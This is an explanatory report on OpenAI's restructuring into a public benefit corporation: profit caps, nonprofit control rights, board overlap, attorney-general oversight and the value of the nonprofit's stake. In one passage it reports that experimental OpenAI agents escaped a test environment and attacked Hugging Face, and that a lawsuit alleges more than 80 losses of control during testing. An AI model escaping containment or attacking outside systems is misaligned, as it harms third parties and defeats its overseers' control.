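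The case went to trial in spring 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit. His lawyers argued that OpenAI had reduced the nonprofit to a "shell" by moving its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit after 2019. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm, and that his $38 million in donations had no conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

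On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its decision and dismissed the case.

Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding that Musk sued too late confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, but a finding about timing cannot confirm that. The finding also has little bearing on the May 2025 plan, because it rested on what Musk knew more than three years before he sued in 2024. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

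### What the nonprofit lost with the profit caps

The May letter focuses on legal duties, but its signatories also warned that ending the caps on investors' returns could transfer extraordinary wealth from the public to investors. The cap OpenAI published for first-round investors in 2019 was 100 times their investment. If one of them put in $10 million and the investment grew to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion under that cap and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. Without the cap, the investor would keep all $5 billion.

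If the same investment grew to only $500 million, the investor would keep all of it under either system, but the nonprofit's new shares would still be worth something.

The nonprofit's share depends heavily on the size of the cap. With a hypothetical cap of 10 times the investment, the investor in the first example would keep only $100 million, and the nonprofit would get $4.9 billion. OpenAI never fully disclosed its later caps, and Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025 that nobody could fully assess the nonprofit's new stake without them.

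Public Citizen proposed that the for-profit pay the nonprofit at least the difference between OpenAI's value without the profit caps and its value with them. The reasoning is sound, because investors who pay more for uncapped shares are partly paying for profits that would have gone to the nonprofit. Public Citizen suspected that the difference exceeded the $100 billion stake Taylor had announced, since OpenAI's estimated value had risen from $86 billion to $500 billion in less than two years. But it acknowledged that new technology and a growing market share had also raised the value. Outsiders who do not know the terms of the caps cannot easily tell how much of the increase came from removing them.

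## How the disputed points turned out, October 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The LLC became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. A day earlier, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) had signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. It lists what OpenAI promised in return for Bonta not objecting. Jennings set much the same conditions in Delaware's statement of no objection.

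### The directors' duty

Critics had asked in May for a rule that put the mission first in everything the PBC did. The attorneys general got one only for safety and security. On those issues, the PBC's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is stricter than the LLC's old contract, which ranked the mission above profit but let directors consider both. On everything else, directors have the ordinary PBC duty to balance the mission with other interests, including those of stockholders.

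A lot therefore depends on what counts as a safety decision. Delaying a model because it might help someone build a weapon clearly counts. Lobbying against a safety law, or deciding how much computing power safety researchers get, may or may not count. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an op-ed written with Orson Aguilar, that the certificate does not define safety and security decisions. The memorandum does include every decision of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, so the committee can probably widen the category by taking up an issue. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying.

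EyesOnOpenAI's *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) says that OpenAI "quietly dropped" references to safety from its mission during the restructuring. OpenAI (2026) did leave out safety when it gave its mission in a June policy agenda as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". But the memorandum protects the mission stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the report card gives no evidence that OpenAI amended the certificate. In October 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". If that description reflects the certificate, the text that binds the nonprofit still includes safety.

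The shorter wording is therefore probably not a breach. But the commitment is weaker than it sounds. It requires only that the mission in the certificate remain the nonprofit's mission "as of the Recapitalization", which settles what the mission was on the day of the deal but does not expressly stop the nonprofit from amending it later.

The PBC also agreed to publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to pursue the mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed this because it carries over the Charter's promise to stop competing with certain rivals and help them instead. It added that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if the certificate included it, which it does not.

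### What the nonprofit can do

The nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N stock, a special class of shares separate from its ordinary shares. While the nonprofit holds this stock, only its board can appoint the PBC's directors, and the board can also remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its public benefit, sell the company or its material assets, amend its governance guidelines or issue more Class N stock. With some exceptions, it also needs this approval to create other shares with voting rights in director elections.

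OpenAI gave the nonprofit the powers it had promised in its letter of 15 May, with some protection against diluting them. These powers do not let the nonprofit choose the chief executive or decide what products to sell, both of which it could do when it managed the LLC.

Other shareholders also got some power. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a PBC director, though shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26 percent against a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support it. The nonprofit would then choose the replacement. Investors could still threaten to remove directors they thought too devoted to the mission.

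The nonprofit holds its strongest power over the business through its board's Safety and Security Committee. The PBC had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security actions. The committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all of its meetings. The full extent of the committee's authority is harder to judge because the memorandum refers to a September 2024 board document that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal.

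No known public record shows the committee halting a release. The committee may have done so privately, since the memorandum does not require it to publish its decisions.

The nonprofit did lose its special claim on AGI. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to its technology. Not For Private Gain found that neither arrangement remained after the restructuring. The nonprofit now has the same powers over AGI as over any other OpenAI model.

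### Who sits on the two boards

When the deal closed, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. In July 2026 two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the nonprofit's board. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors then sat on both boards, according to the report card.

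Both attorneys general had given OpenAI one year to have a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. Under California's memorandum, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano, who was not a director in October 2025, qualifies if "current" means on the board at the deadline. If it means on the board when OpenAI signed, he does not qualify, and one of the existing directors should have left the PBC's board.

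The attorneys general seem more likely to have meant the looser reading. Delaware's summary calls for at least two directors who are not on the PBC's board and does not use the word "current". Not For Private Gain, which had studied both documents, urged OpenAI to meet the requirement by appointing someone new, and even the report card counts Christiano's appointment as meeting it. But the stricter reading would have separated the boards more, because someone would have had to leave the PBC's board.

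Not For Private Gain argued that if the directors who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the PBC, their power to appoint and remove directors mostly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defense against a hostile takeover by Musk. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, and the PBC's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

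The PBC's board must also have a majority of independent directors, but the board decides who is independent. The report card questions the directors' outside interests, citing documents from Musk's trial. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. The report card calls this a pattern of self-dealing. A stake in a supplier is a good reason for someone other than the board to check its judgments about independence, though it does not prove that a contract was bad for OpenAI or that the director took part in the decision.

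### What the attorneys general can enforce

The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material weakening of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. His office can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. He has no veto, so he would presumably have to go to court to stop a change he opposed.

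Senior PBC staff must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The PBC must also report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

Not For Private Gain described oversight by the attorneys general as narrower than before but possibly more active in practice. They can still enforce the nonprofit directors' duties and, in principle, could step in if the committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They have less to enforce in the rest of the business, but they now have a list of specific promises and regular meetings at which to ask about them.

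In July 2026, Bracy and Aguilar wrote that the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. His office opened a formal investigation in September, after experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation on 16 November.

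California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and put growth ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI had said in August that it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

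Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He could have brought the same kind of case against a company not controlled by a nonprofit, so the suit does little to test his power over the charity. It may be a better test of whether OpenAI shares information as promised. The memorandum entitles his office to "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, but a year later Bonta complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If his complaint is accurate, the meetings had not given him what he needed in a serious case.

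Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The orders would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than the penalties, unless the court counts a very large number of violations.

### What the nonprofit's stake is worth

The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the PBC's ordinary shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Not For Private Gain noted that a stake of about $30 billion was reportedly under discussion in January 2025, so the nonprofit received much more than it might have.

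The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to more shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the nonprofit will get "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold "after 15 years", but does not say how much. Not For Private Gain took this to mean a tenfold rise at any time within 15 years, and worried that the warrant would give the nonprofit a reason to favor speed over caution. The nonprofit would have less reason to hurry if the price is tested only at the end of the 15 years.

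The New York Times reported on 1 December 2026 that the nonprofit had valued its holdings at $167 billion in a tax filing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the article, which divides the value at the end of 2025 into $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. Those rights may be the warrant, since the nonprofit's 26 percent stake did not include it. The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million during the year.

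The Times said the stake had almost certainly gained value in 2026 as OpenAI's valuation rose. The nonprofit's percentage can still fall, because each sale of new shares dilutes existing holders. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to a tenth of those outstanding, 26 percent would become about 23.6 percent. Bracy and Aguilar were still using the 26 percent figure in July 2026, but it is unclear how far later share sales have reduced or will reduce it.

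It is much harder to say whether this was a fair exchange for the old claims. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, because it was giving up most of the profits from a future in which AGI goes well. OpenAI answers that the warrant covers that future.

The nonprofit's old claim was worth whatever OpenAI's owners eventually received above the combined profit caps. Its new claim is worth 26 percent of everything, before dilution. The table below compares the two claims for two possible cap totals, Matt Levine's estimate of $272 billion and a hypothetical $1 trillion. It leaves out the nonprofit's old capped stake and the new warrant.

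| Eventual value of OpenAI | Old claim, caps total $272 billion | Old claim, caps total $1 trillion | New claim, 26 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$300 billion** | $28 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| **$500 billion** | $228 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| **$1 trillion** | $728 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| **$5 trillion** | $4.73 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With caps of $272 billion, the nonprofit would have been better off under the old arrangement once OpenAI was worth more than about $368 billion. With caps of $1 trillion, the threshold would be about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps or the full terms of the warrant, so outsiders cannot tell which figure for the caps is closer to the truth. To judge which arrangement was better for the nonprofit, they would also need to know how likely each valuation of OpenAI is, and how much less the company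 might have been worth if it had kept the caps and raised less money.

### How critics and OpenAI judged the result

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. It considered the nonprofit's new form of control "a significant downgrade" from its management of the LLC. It also suggested signs of good faith to look for over the following year, including full-time staff for the Safety and Security Committee, a chief executive for the nonprofit other than Altman, and a new independent director with relevant expertise. Christiano's appointment seems to meet the last of these.

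EyesOnOpenAI was harsher a year later. Its *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also criticized OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams. It says in one place that this happened after the restructuring and in another that it took roughly two years, so at least some of it came before the deal. The report card also says, incorrectly, that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly. The memorandum does require the PBC to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, so the nonprofit's board can act if the committee is short of staff.

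In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), OpenAI said that the recapitalization "maintains the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". This claim compares OpenAI with its rivals, so it could be true even though the nonprofit has less power than before. OpenAI also said that the PBC form ensures that its mission and commercial success "advance together", but critics had always worried about what would happen when they did not.

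### The planned stock listing

By July 2026 OpenAI had filed initial paperwork to list its shares on the stock market. Bracy and Aguilar said the listing could value the company at as much as $1 trillion. In October the report card still described the listing as upcoming. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its governance. Ten state attorneys general have separately asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings.

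A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because the Class N stock would keep its rights. The listing could reveal some of the missing facts, since companies normally have to describe their share classes, warrants and dealings with insiders before they sell shares to the public. However, Bracy and Aguilar warned that the SEC had proposed lighter disclosure rules for the most valuable companies.

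It would also let the nonprofit sell ordinary shares more easily, which it may need to do to pay the $25 billion it has pledged to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. If the nonprofit sold its whole stake, it would still appoint the PBC's directors, but the other shareholders could remove one by a two-thirds majority because the nonprofit would have no ordinary shares to vote against the removal.
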